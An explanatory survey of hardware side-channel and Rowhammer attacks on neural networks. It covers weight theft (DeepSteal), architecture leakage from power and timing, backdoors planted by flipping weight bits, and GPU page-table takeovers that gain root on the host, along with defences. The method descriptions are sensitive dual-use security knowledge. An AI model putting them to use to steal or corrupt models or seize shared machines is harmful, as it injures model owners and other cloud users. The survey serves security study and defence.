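# Hardware fault and side-channel attacks on neural networks at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

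## How can a program read or change a neural network it has no access to?

A neural network consists of weights and an architecture. The weights are a very large set of numbers, learned during training, that determine how the network behaves. The architecture is the fixed procedure for combining the weights with an input, defined by the number, type, size and order of the network's layers. Anyone who obtains both has a complete copy of the model. While the model runs, both are in ordinary computer memory, where the operating system protects them like any program's data, by refusing other programs' requests to read or write them.

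A program can use hardware attacks to get around restrictions on its access to a neural network. A side channel is an unintended physical or timing effect, such as a delay or a change in power draw, from which one program can infer another's secrets. A fault attack causes hardware errors, such as changes to stored bits. Researchers have used both to attack neural networks since the late 2010s, and several of the main results appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy ("the Symposium"), an annual academic conference that began in 1980.

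In most of these attacks, a company runs a model on a rented cloud server to answer customers' queries, and the attacker is another customer of the cloud provider who runs a program without special privileges on the same server. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2022), which describes the first attack to take weights from memory remotely, assumes that the operating system works correctly and blocks all direct access between programs. It also assumes that the attacker's program is already on the right physical machine, which is hard to arrange in a large data centre. Ristenpart and colleagues showed in 2009 that a customer of Amazon's cloud could do this, and later papers mostly assume that the attacker has done so.

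An attacker without access to a neural network may want to steal it or corrupt it. Theft leaves the model working and its owner unaware. The architecture is worth stealing even without the weights. Someone who can only send queries can train a substitute model on the answers, but Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *DeepTheft* that this works badly against complicated models unless the attacker knows the architecture. Corrupting a model requires a way to write to memory, but Rakin and colleagues cite experiments in which changing only a few tens of weights, out of millions, wrecked a network.

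### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as charge in a cell. A full charge stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others. The cells lie in rows, typically of 65,536. The hardware that manages the memory can only open a whole row at a time, by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Because charge leaks away, this hardware also reopens every row at a fixed interval, generally 64 milliseconds, which restores the charge.

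DRAM rows are so close together that raising the voltage on one row's wire slightly activates the cells next to it and makes them leak charge faster. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same aggressor row so often between two refreshes that some cells in the neighbouring target row lose enough charge for their bits to flip. Permission checks don't prevent this, because the program only accesses addresses that belong to it. Page tables isolate programs by recording which physical memory each program's addresses refer to, but they don't account for which rows are neighbours.

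Kim and colleagues described the effect in 2014. They tested 129 memory modules and found bit flips in 110 of them, as they recount in *RowHammer* (2016). A year after the discovery, Seaborn and Dullien used such flips to escape from a sandbox in the Chrome browser and gain administrator rights.

The standard defence inside the memory is targeted refresh, in which the hardware detects rows that a program opens suspiciously often and refreshes their neighbours early. Its effectiveness depends on how reliably the hardware detects those rows, and manufacturers long kept the details secret. Two of the major ones published descriptions of their defences only in 2023, according to *Retrospective* (2023), by Rowhammer's discoverers. Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, reverse-engineered the targeted refresh in DDR5, the newest generation of desktop and server memory. They found considerably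 fewer blind spots than in the older DDR4, but enough for an attack to succeed. Google, which took part in the work, describes the result in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* as the first Rowhammer attack to gain elevated privileges on a standard desktop with DDR5.

The other defence is an error-correcting code (ECC). The memory typically stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one flipped bit in that block and detect two. If the hardware finds an error it cannot correct, it usually halts the machine, so a careless attacker only causes a crash. However, ECC was designed for stray flips from causes such as cosmic rays, and Cojocar and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can defeat it by carefully placing enough flips within one block.

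### Reading with Rowhammer

An attacker can use Rowhammer to read memory as well as change it, because a cell's tendency to flip depends on the bits directly above and below it. A charged cell flips most readily between two discharged cells and usually keeps its value between two charged ones. Kim and colleagues noticed this pattern in 2014. Kwong, Genkin and colleagues turned it into an attack called *RAMBleed*, which they presented at the Symposium in 2020.

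Suppose the attacker owns a memory cell that Rowhammer can flip from 1 to 0, and the rows above and below it hold copies of the victim's secret. The attacker sets the cell to 1 and hammers those two rows. If the secret bit in that column is 0, the three bits are 0-1-0 and the middle one flips to 0. If the secret bit is 1, they are 1-1-1 and the middle one stays 1. The attacker can therefore learn the secret bit by reading the attacker's own cell. Hammering the rows doesn't require permission to read the secret, because a row can hold data from two programs, and the attacker opens the whole row by reading the half that belongs to the attacker. The victim's data never changes, so software that checks it for tampering finds nothing wrong.

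Under favourable conditions, Kwong and colleagues read three to four bits a second with 90% accuracy. On their main target, OpenSSH, a widely used program for encrypted remote login, the rate dropped to about 0.3 bits a second and the accuracy to 82%, partly because the secret did not always land where they needed it. They still recovered the server's complete 2048-bit RSA key, which an attacker can use to impersonate the server. RSA software stores the private key as several mathematically related numbers, and by using the known relations, an algorithm corrected the errors and filled in the missing third of the bits in about three minutes. Before the attack, they had spent 34 hours searching for usable memory cells.

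ECC slowed this attack but did not stop it. Correcting a flipped bit causes a delay long enough for the attacker to measure, which reveals the flip even though the memory has repaired it. Kwong and colleagues read 0.64 bits a second from ECC modules with 73% accuracy. Memory encryption does stop the attack, because the leaked bits are encrypted. The researchers tested only DDR3, an older generation of memory than the DDR5 in the *Phoenix* work, and left tests of newer kinds to others.

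An attacker has longer to read a model's weights than a key, because the weights stay in memory for as long as the model runs, whereas a program can erase a key moments after using it. But the weights contain far more bits, and they have no algebraic relation to one another that an attacker could use to correct misread bits. Rakin and colleagues count 1,056 million bits in VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards, at eight bits per weight. Reading them all at four bits a second would take more than eight years. *DeepSteal* therefore needed a faster way to read weights and a way to use an incomplete copy.

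### What timing and power give away

Other side channels are faster and need no faulty memory, but they reveal a different kind of secret. The classic example uses the cache, a small, fast memory in the processor that keeps recently used data and code. Programs that use the same software library often share one copy of its code. In Flush+Reload, which Yarom and Falkner described in 2014, the attacker removes a piece of this shared code from the cache, waits briefly, and measures how long it takes to load again. If it loads quickly, the victim used it during the wait.

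Watching a processor's cache can expose an encryption program's key. Yarom and Falkner attacked GnuPG, which at the time did an extra multiplication for every key bit that was 1, so the sequence of operations revealed the key. A neural network's weights rarely leak this way, because the processor runs the same matrix-multiplication code in the same order and over the same addresses whatever the weights are. But the number of times the loops in that code repeat depends on the size of the matrices. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) used this to work out the architecture of complex networks from cache activity on ordinary processors. Specialised hardware can also leak weights. In 2018, Hua and colleagues recovered both weights and structure by watching an accelerator chip's memory traffic, but their network was shallow and they needed physical access to the chip.

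Congestion inside a server leaks similar information. PCIe is the link that connects the processor to the GPU, the network card and fast disks. Processors have few PCIe connections, so servers often route several devices through one switch, and when one device fills the link the others have to wait. *Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021), presented at that year's Symposium, measured these delays. The attacker works from a second machine and runs no program on the victim's server. They send a stream of tiny read requests to the server's network card, which can fetch permitted data from memory without involving the processor, and time the replies. The interval between replies was about 1.3 microseconds on an idle link and 9.6 on a busy one.

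Meanwhile the victim trained one of ten models on the server's GPU. A classifier that Tan and colleagues had trained on example recordings of all ten identified the right one every time. This was a fairly easy test, because the models were very different, ranging from a simple logistic regression to the deep image classifier Inception-v3, and the classifier only had to choose among models it had been trained to recognise. An attacker facing an unfamiliar architecture would have to split the recordings into individual layers, and when Tan and colleagues tried this, they could not get a satisfactory result. They tested the attack only in their laboratory because they found no public cloud that rented out the right kind of network connection. A variant that identified the web pages a victim visited worked on Alibaba's cloud with 91% accuracy.

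*DeepTheft*, presented by Gao and colleagues at the Symposium in 2024, did recover individual layers from a cruder signal. Intel and AMD processors contain an energy meter that software can read about a thousand times a second. Linux stopped giving ordinary programs access to the readings after Lipp and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could be used to recover secrets. Docker, a system for running programs in separate containers on one machine, still made the readings available inside containers, so an attacker in one container could track the power draw of the processor and memory while a model in another answered a query.

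At that rate some layers leave only one or two readings. Gao and colleagues trained a neural network to label each reading with the type of layer then running, which divides the recording into layers, and trained further networks to estimate each layer's settings. The awkward setting was the number of kernels in a convolutional layer, meaning how many small grids of weights the layer slides across an image, because it can take so many values. They got at it indirectly. The signal from a layer grows roughly in proportion to the work the layer does, and for a convolutional layer

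work = (input channels × kernel size²) × (number of kernels × output height × output width) × images in the batch.

By this stage the attacker knows every term on the right-hand side except the number of kernels. The attacker can calculate that number from an estimate of the total work, then round it to the nearest power of two, since designers usually choose powers of two.

Gao and colleagues trained their system on recordings from 10,000 architectures and tested it on 1,152 others with up to 152 layers. Using one recording per architecture, it recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy, based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered sequence into the true one. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false identifications, was 99.60% for the layers' settings.

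These figures depend a good deal on the conditions. Agreement on the sequence of layers fell to 59.83% when the victim's processor was a different Intel model from the one used in training, but a modest number of recordings from the new processor brought it back to 97.55%. Running a web server alongside lowered agreement by only a few points, but a deliberately heavy workload lowered it to 46.71%. The victims were all image-recognition networks of a few common types, and each query contained at least 64 images. A service that processed images one at a time would leave far fewer readings per layer. Gao and colleagues confirmed that a program could read the meter on some types of machine rented from Amazon's cloud, but they did not carry out the full theft there.

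The researchers reported the leak to Docker in July 2023, and its security team began preparing a fix. Blocking access to the meter would not be enough to stop the attack, because the same method worked almost as well, at 99.04%, on the processor's changing clock frequency, which unprivileged programs on an ordinary Linux server could read.

Neither *Invisible Probe* nor *DeepTheft* recovered any weights, and signals this coarse seem unlikely to reveal them. One power reading covers a thousandth of a second, long enough for millions of multiplications, so the effect of any single weight is lost in the total. Rowhammer is a more promising way to reach the weights because it acts on individual bits.

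The Symposium published Cojocar and colleagues' attack on ECC in 2019, *RAMBleed* in 2020, *Invisible Probe* and Lipp and colleagues' work on the energy meter in 2021, *DeepSteal* in 2022, *DeepTheft* in 2024 and *Phoenix* in 2026. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Rowhammer to take over a GPU's page tables. Much of the related work appeared at two other large security conferences, USENIX Security and ACM CCS. USENIX Security published Flush+Reload and *Cache Telepathy*, and CCS published Ristenpart and colleagues' study of shared cloud machines and, in 2018, an early side-channel attack on GPUs by Naghibijouybari and colleagues.

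## How did DeepSteal recover weights, and how much did it get?

DeepSteal has two stages. In the first, called HammerLeak, the attacker uses Rowhammer to read as many bits of the victim's weights as possible. In the second, the attacker uses those bits to constrain the weights of a substitute model, and training fills in the rest.

Rakin and colleagues assume that the attacker can run a program on the victim's machine and already knows the model's architecture, for instance from a side channel. The attacker also has up to 10% of the labelled training data. The attacker cannot see the model's outputs, which makes the task harder than in most research on model theft, where the attacker relies on them.

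### HammerLeak

RAMBleed needs two copies of the secret. OpenSSH produces them, but PyTorch, the machine-learning software that ran the victim models, does not. HammerLeak therefore works with a single copy and uses the attacker's own data in place of the other.

Suppose the attacker owns a weak cell that Rowhammer can flip from 0 to 1. The attacker stores 0 in it and 1 in the cell directly below, while the cell directly above holds a secret bit from one of the victim's weights. The attacker then hammers the rows above and below. If the secret bit is 1, the column holds 1-0-1 and the middle cell flips to 1. If the secret bit is 0, the column holds 0-0-1 and the middle cell stays at 0. With a cell that flips from 1 to 0, the attacker reverses both stored bits, and a flip means the secret bit is 0.

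In RAMBleed, either both or neither of the middle cell's neighbours hold the opposite value. In DeepSteal, either both or only one do. This difference is smaller, so the attacker needs cells that behave consistently. Rakin and colleagues tested the memory beforehand and used only the cells that flipped reliably, about 70% of those that flipped at all.

A weak cell reveals only the bit directly above or below it. The operating system allocates memory in blocks called pages, which typically hold about 4,000 eight-bit weights, and the attacker usually learns only one or a few bits of a page at a time. To read the rest, the attacker has to repeatedly get the page moved next to other weak cells.

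The attacker can influence where the operating system puts the victim's pages. The attacker's program first claims most of the machine's memory, which makes the operating system move the victim's weights to disk. The program then frees some pages next to weak cells. When the victim next needs its weights, Linux loads them into the pages that programs on the same processor core freed most recently, so the attacker can predict where each weight will go. Linux's list of these pages is too short for a whole model, so the attacker frees them in small batches and uses Flush+Reload on PyTorch's shared code to track which layer the victim is computing. Because PyTorch's code is public, the attacker can also work out which weight each stolen bit belongs to.

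In each round, claiming the memory took about 12 seconds and freeing the pages took 21 seconds. Hammering about 3,000 rows took another 200 seconds, but the victim didn't have to be answering queries during that time, because its weights stay in place between queries.

Rakin and colleagues concentrated on pages from which they could read at least one most significant bit. After about 4,000 rounds on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, they had recovered around 90% of the weights' most significant bits, at a rate of 11 a second. Counting the less significant bits that also leaked brings the rate to roughly 70 bits a second, compared with three or four for RAMBleed. The improvement comes largely from reading hundreds or thousands of pages in every round.

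### Mean Clustering training

The most significant bits are more useful to the attacker because they narrow down a weight's value the most. A signed 8-bit weight can be anything from −128 to 127. A weight of 93, for example, is 01011101 in binary. The first bit, 0, shows that the weight is between 0 and 127. The second bit, 1, narrows this to 64 to 127, and the third, 0, to 64 to 95. The last bit alone would show only that the weight is odd. The attacker therefore uses a stolen bit only if they also know all the more significant bits of the same weight.

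The substitute has the victim's architecture, and the way each weight is trained depends on which of its bits the attacker knows. If all eight bits are known, the attacker fixes the weight at that value. If only the first few are known, the weight starts in the middle of its possible range, which is 79.5 in the example with three known bits, and training can adjust it. If the first bit is missing, the weight starts at a random value and trains freely.

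For the partly known weights, Rakin and colleagues add a penalty, which they call Mean Clustering, to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (sum over all layers of ‖W − W_mean‖)

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how badly a model's predictions fit the labelled examples. W is the weights in a layer, W_mean is the midpoints of their possible ranges, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If a weight moves outside its range, the training program moves it back inside. In the last few iterations, the program drops both the penalty and the limits and makes only small adjustments.

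The penalty can pull a weight away from its true value. When the attacker knows only that a weight is not negative, the penalty pulls it towards 63.5, the middle of its range, even if the right value is 3. Rakin and colleagues accept that this introduces a bias, but argue that it does little harm because λ is tiny, around 0.0001 or less, so the labelled examples have more influence on the weight's final value. They also trained substitutes from the same stolen bits with and without the penalty. After 3,000 rounds of HammerLeak, the penalty raised the ResNet-18 substitute's accuracy on test images from 78.81% to 86.32%. The gain was smaller for VGG-11, from 78.65% to 81.03%.

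### Results

The victim models ran in PyTorch on an Intel i5-4570, a desktop processor from 2013, with 4 GB modules of DDR3 memory. Each weight had eight bits. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each image 32 pixels square. The attacker had 4,096 of the 50,000 training images, about 8%. Rakin and colleagues trained three substitute models for each case and reported the worst.

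DeepSteal evaluates the substitute model with three measures. Accuracy is the share of test images that the substitute classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the victim still classifies correctly after the attacker has changed them slightly until the substitute misclassifies them, so a lower figure is better for the attacker.

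| Victim model and what the attacker knows | Days | Accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, architecture only | – | 73.18% | 74.29% | 61.33% |
| ResNet-18, most significant bits, 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 76.61% | 77.56% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-18, most significant bits, 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 86.93% | 88.51% | 8.13% |
| ResNet-18, most significant bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 89.59% | 91.6% | 1.61% |
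| ResNet-18, everything | – | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-11, architecture only | – | 70.76% | 72.06% | 61.19% |
| VGG-11, most significant bits, 4,000 rounds | 8.9 | 81.56% | 83.33% | 18.55% |
| VGG-11, all usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 84.59% | 86.24% | 16.87% |
| VGG-11, everything | – | 89.96% | 100% | 4.63% |

According to slides from a talk by Rakin and colleagues, 1,500 rounds recovered 60% of ResNet-18's most significant bits, but the substitute model was only a few points more accurate than one trained from the architecture alone. Most of the improvement came between 1,500 and 3,000 rounds, as the share of bits recovered rose to 80%.

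Using the less significant bits as well helped with VGG-11 but not with ResNet-18. For ResNet-18, accuracy after 4,000 rounds was slightly lower, at 89.05%, and the attack took a day and a half longer. For ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, the substitute reached 90.16% accuracy after 17.4 days with only the most significant bits, and 88.17% after 20.4 days with all the usable bits. The paper's text describes the extra bits as a marginal improvement for both ResNets, but its table shows that they lowered accuracy.

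The size of VGG-11 is also in doubt. Rakin and colleagues give it 132 million weights, 12 times as many as ResNet-18, yet the attack on it was faster. They probably attacked a smaller version. Researchers who use VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 commonly shrink its last few layers, which hold most of the weights, leaving about 9 million. The paper's appendix describes the models but gives no count for VGG-11. Rakin's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Exploration of Security and Privacy Challenges through Adversarial Weight Perturbation*, repeats the larger number. If they did attack the smaller version, DeepSteal has worked only on networks with at most tens of millions of weights.

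### How close the substitute came to the original

DeepSteal's best ResNet-18 substitute had a fidelity of 91.6%, meaning it classified about one image in twelve differently from the victim model. The attack therefore fell short of "identical model recovery", although the slides by Rakin and colleagues present it as a practical route to that goal.

HammerLeak also misread some bits, getting 95.7% right in tests on four memory modules filled with random data. If the errors are independent, an attacker who has read all eight bits of a weight will have the right value about 70% of the time. Such errors matter less for a neural network than for an encryption key, which has to be exact. When Rakin and colleagues added random errors to the stolen bits, error rates up to 5% had almost no effect on the ResNet-18 substitute. Its accuracy held up at 10%, but the altered images fooled the victim less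 often.

The substitute's accuracy depended heavily on how much training data the attacker had. With stolen bits, the ResNet-18 substitute reached 71.22% accuracy using 1% of the data, 79.21% using 2%, and 84.86% using 4%. An attacker with the architecture and 8% of the data, but no stolen weights, could reach 73.18%, more than the substitute achieved with stolen bits and 1% of the data.

The architecture-only substitute is also a rather weak baseline, because there are better ways to train on little data. For the WideResNet-28 network, Rakin and colleagues cite a method that enlarges a small dataset with altered copies of its images and reaches 87.7% accuracy, while DeepSteal's substitute reached 91.93%. Measured against that method, the stolen bits added about four points of accuracy, rather than the 16 that the ResNet-18 results suggest.

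The recovered weight information made much more difference for fooling the victim model. In a comparison on ResNet-18, the victim correctly classified 20.47% of images from an existing attack that needs no inside knowledge of the model, but only 1.2% of those made with DeepSteal.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, stolen bits raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.81% to 59.8%, but it agreed with the victim on only 64.11% of images. On a set of German traffic signs, the architecture-only substitute already had 98.67% accuracy, so the stolen bits could hardly improve it. They did make the traffic-sign model easier to fool, lowering its accuracy under attack from 68.28% to 43.5%, but an attacker with the exact weights could have lowered it to 4.32%.

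### Would it work on other machines?

HammerLeak depends on having many weak memory cells. In the modules Rakin and colleagues used, 0.017% of cells could flip, and 71% of pages contained at least one. They consider this a moderate level, because earlier researchers had found modules in which more than 98% of rows were vulnerable.

All of the experiments used DDR3 memory, which was already old in 2022. Rakin and colleagues argue that DDR4 is exposed too, because its bit flips depend on neighbouring bits in the same way and take fewer accesses to cause. They expect the theft to take about as long on DDR4 as on DDR3, because targeted refresh makes the hammering more complicated but the attacker still has to finish between two refreshes.

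Other research supports the claim that DDR4 is vulnerable. *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (2022), a review of the field, describes some newer attacks on DDR4 as relatively easy, and *Phoenix* has since extended Rowhammer to DDR5. The prediction about speed is less certain. An attacker may need only a few well-placed flips to gain administrator rights, whereas HammerLeak needs many cells to flip reliably for days. If targeted refresh prevents a flip that should have happened, the attacker records the wrong bit. Cloud servers also generally use ECC memory, which slowed RAMBleed considerably.

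The way HammerLeak moves pages may be a bigger obstacle. It requires the attacker and victim to get memory from the same copy of Linux, on the same processor core. This can happen when customers' programs run in containers on one machine. But cloud providers often give each customer a virtual machine with its own operating system and share of memory, and the published method would probably not work between virtual machines. An operator might also notice something wrong, since each of the 4,000 rounds starts by forcing the model out to disk.

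The victim models were small enough to run on a CPU, with their weights in main memory. Large models usually run on GPUs, which have separate memory that DeepSteal was not designed to reach.

### Defences

Rakin and colleagues tested one defence, adversarial training, which trains the model to classify altered images correctly. The defended ResNet-18 correctly classified 76.78% of the altered images made with DeepSteal, not much below the 80.42% for those made from the architecture alone. But the defence lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered images from 93.16% to 83.62%. It also did not prevent the theft, as the substitute's accuracy was 82.84%, within a percentage point of the victim's.

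Encryption would prevent the theft. The machine-learning software could keep the weights encrypted in memory and decrypt each part just before using it. Rakin and colleagues put the delay at eight processor cycles for every 128 bits, or 16 weights, and expect this to slow a model substantially, though they did not measure it. Confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory before the data leaves the processor, would also leave the attacker with useless bits. At the time, the protected area of memory was too small for most neural networks, so the processor would have had to keep moving pages in and out of it, which would have slowed the model considerably. Rakin and colleagues recommended new designs suited to machine learning.

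### Later work

DeepSteal's second stage does not depend on Rowhammer. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) applied it to microcontrollers, the small chips in household and industrial devices. These chips store a model in flash memory, where Rowhammer doesn't work, but an attacker with physical access can use a laser to force a chosen bit to 1 as the chip reads it. If the model's output changes, the bit was 0, but if it stays the same, either the bit was already 1 or the change was too small to affect the output.

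To reduce this ambiguity, Hector and colleagues designed inputs for which the model's prediction was uncertain, so that a small change in a weight was more likely to change the output. They also reasoned that if changing a minor bit affects the output, changing a more significant bit of the same weight should too, so a significant bit that seems to have no effect is probably already 1. In simulations on a network with about 89,000 weights, 1,500 such inputs were enough to recover 90% of the most significant bits. With Mean Clustering and 8% of the training data, the substitute reached 85.58% fidelity and 75.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.4% accuracy for the victim.

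Without any training, the same stolen bits gave an accuracy of only 26.02%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attacker in this case also needs to see the model's outputs, which DeepSteal does not require. In a first experiment with a real laser, Hector and colleagues recovered 90% of the most significant bits of an even smaller network in about three hours.

An exact copy also seems hard to get by measuring a chip's power use. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) simulated attacks that compare the power draw with guesses about the weights, and left out the noise that would complicate real measurements. Even without that noise, recovering all the weights involved difficulties that do not arise with encryption keys. For example, the data tend to vary less as they pass through the network, which gives the attacker less to compare.

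*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) comes closest to replicating HammerLeak. It describes a very similar way of placing the victim's pages and reading their bits, but it also uses DDR3 memory and a processor from the same Intel family, so it adds no evidence about newer machines. This attack reads the weights only to prepare for corrupting the model by flipping some of their bits.

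## What can flipped bits do to a model, and to the machine that runs it?

A single bit flip in the right place can ruin a model, whereas stealing one with Rowhammer takes days because the attacker needs millions of bits.

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Its value is normally

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

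The number 0.5 is 1 × 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. The same flip multiplies nearly any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536. Most trained weights lie in that range, so most have a 0 in this position that could flip to 1. The enormous weight then far outweighs the others in its layer, and the error carries through to the model's answer.

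Weights stored as eight-bit integers are more robust. Flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps on a scale of 256, which is a large error but keeps the weight within its usual range. An attacker therefore usually needs several carefully chosen flips. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan's Bit-Flip Attack searched for the few bits that would do a network the most damage if flipped. A year later, Yao, Rakin and Fan's DeepHammer used Rowhammer to flip such bits, by finding which memory cells could flip and getting the chosen weights placed in them.

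### Backdoors

The owner of a wrecked model will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, and then gives an answer the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, and the owner may discover this by inspecting the data or testing the model before using it. Bit flips happen after those checks and change only the copy of the model in memory, not the file on disk.

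The attacker needs a copy of the model to work out which weights most strongly affect its answer to an input with the trigger. Early designs assumed that any bit could flip. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, a design called TBT required 84 flips and a later one, ProFlip, required 12. In real memory, only about 0.05% of cells may be weak enough to flip, and a page rarely has them in exactly the places these designs require.

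Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, were the first to plant a backdoor in a classifier on real hardware. They allowed at most one deliberate flip per memory page, so the attacker only had to find one suitable weak cell for each. Flipping 10 of ResNet-20's 2.2 million bits made it assign the attacker's chosen label to 92% of images containing the trigger, while it still classified more than 89% of ordinary test images correctly.

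Hammering a page also flips any other weak cells in it. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier designs ignored these extra flips, so the backdoor that ended up in memory differed from the one the attacker designed. They suspect that the published results often reflect one favourable outcome on one memory chip. According to *BridgeHammer* (2026), Tol and colleagues did match their flips to the memory they had, but tolerated the extra ones.

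Roy and colleagues instead start from a record of every flip that a particular chip produces, and search for the placement of the model's pages in which all the flips together, wanted and unwanted, make the best backdoor. They tested this on three DDR4 chips with ResNet-20 and VGG-16. The models gave the attacker's answer for close to 90% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. That accuracy is lower than Tol and colleagues', so making the attack work reliably on different chips may reduce accuracy.

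The attack is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must have an exact copy of the model, map the weak cells of the victim's own memory beforehand, and control where the victim's pages go. Copies of published models are easy to get, but the attacker would have to steal the weights of a secret model first.

### Flips in GPU memory

These attacks all hammered a computer's main memory. A GPU's own memory is harder to hammer because it takes about four times as long to respond, it refreshes its rows more often, and NVIDIA does not publish which addresses belong to which rows.

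Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, worked out the rows from differences in access time, and made up for the slow memory by running many threads in parallel. They attacked the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, with ECC switched off. They found only eight flips in the four banks, or sections of memory, that they hammered. But a single flip in the top exponent bit lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points in each of five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. The largest drop was from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

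### Why page tables matter more than weights

A flipped weight changes one number, and the attacker has to accept whatever effect that has. In 2026 the Symposium published three attacks on the GPU's page tables, which are a more useful target. GDDRHammer and GeForge came from two teams working independently, and GPUBreach came from the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer.

A GPU keeps its page tables in the same memory as its users' data. Each entry stores the number of the physical page an address refers to, so if a bit of that number flips, the address refers to a different page. The attacker arranges for one of their own addresses to flip to a page that holds another part of their own page table. They can then edit the table as if it were ordinary data and point their addresses at any page on the GPU. This lets them read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users'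 models, wherever the weak cells are.

NVIDIA's driver, the software that manages the GPU, at first keeps page tables away from users' data, so an attacker has no neighbouring rows to hammer. But Lin and colleagues found that when this area fills up, the driver puts new page tables in the same memory pool as users' data. For GPUBreach, they hammered six banks of an A6000 and found 34 flips, nine of which could usefully redirect a page-table entry. Each useful flip took about three hours to find. After that, taking over the GPU's memory took 17 seconds on average.

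The damage can spread beyond the GPU because its page tables can refer to pages in the computer's main memory. Hardware called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device may reach. When it is off, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can read and change all of main memory, including the operating system's record of who has administrator, or root, rights. GDDRHammer and GeForge both took over the host computer this way. Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Bit flips are widespread in GDDR6 memory, according to the two teams' website, *GPU Memory Exploits*, which cites GDDRHammer's survey of 25 GPUs with that memory.

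GPUBreach took over the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU still has to let the GPU reach a small area of main memory where it leaves messages for its driver, which runs with the operating system's full privileges. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from this area without checking them. They changed one such value to make the driver write past the space set aside for the messages, and used that write to gain root access.

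This attack assumes that the attacker has already used another side channel to learn where the operating system keeps certain data. The Symposium's reviewers also pointed out that Lin and colleagues carried out the whole attack on only one GPU. The team found no bit flips on two others, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, so they simulated flips to test the step from the GPU to the host.

### What GPUBreach did to models

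An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory can change the code that uses a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. Lin and colleagues changed a single branch in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. A branch is an instruction that decides which part of a program runs next, and the code contained 5,436 of them. Lin and colleagues made a thousand random attempts over 24 hours and found no branch that ruined every model. They then disabled progressively smaller parts of the code to see which ones mattered, which took less than two hours.

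The search used only one model, AlexNet, but the same change ruined all five image classifiers tested. Their accuracy fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The models still produced valid outputs, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

Lin and colleagues consider this stealthier than flipping weights, because checking the weights would reveal nothing wrong and users cannot inspect the code in GPU memory. However, anyone who tested the model on a few images with known answers would see that it had stopped working. The reviewers were not very impressed by this result, since an attacker who can already read and write all of the GPU's memory could obviously do it.

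GPUBreach can also copy weights. Lin and colleagues used it to copy openly available language models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families, each with seven or eight billion weights. The victim was a long-running server that shared a GPU with the attacker's program, and ECC was off. A complete copy was about 16 GB and took a minute and a half, whereas DeepSteal took days to get part of a far smaller model.

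They used the copies only to identify the models. For each layer they calculated simple statistics, such as the average weight and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of known models. This matched all 11 versions they tried, including fine-tuned ones, to the right family. They left rebuilding a working model from a copy for future research.

### ECC and GPUThor

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised its customers to switch on ECC, as reported in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The advice was reasonable at the time because, according to the GPUHammer website, all the flips seen so far had been single ones, which ECC can correct. But ECC takes up 6.25% of an A6000's memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. In their work on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

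The same group then defeated ECC. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), presented at ACM CCS in November, greatly increased the number of flips. Earlier GPU attacks spent much of their time accessing decoy rows to divert the memory's targeted refresh. Requesting the aggressor rows more often did not help, because the GPU merged repeated requests for the same row. Lin and colleagues found out when this merging happens and how to avoid it, which let them access the aggressor rows up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer had.

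| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per GB, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

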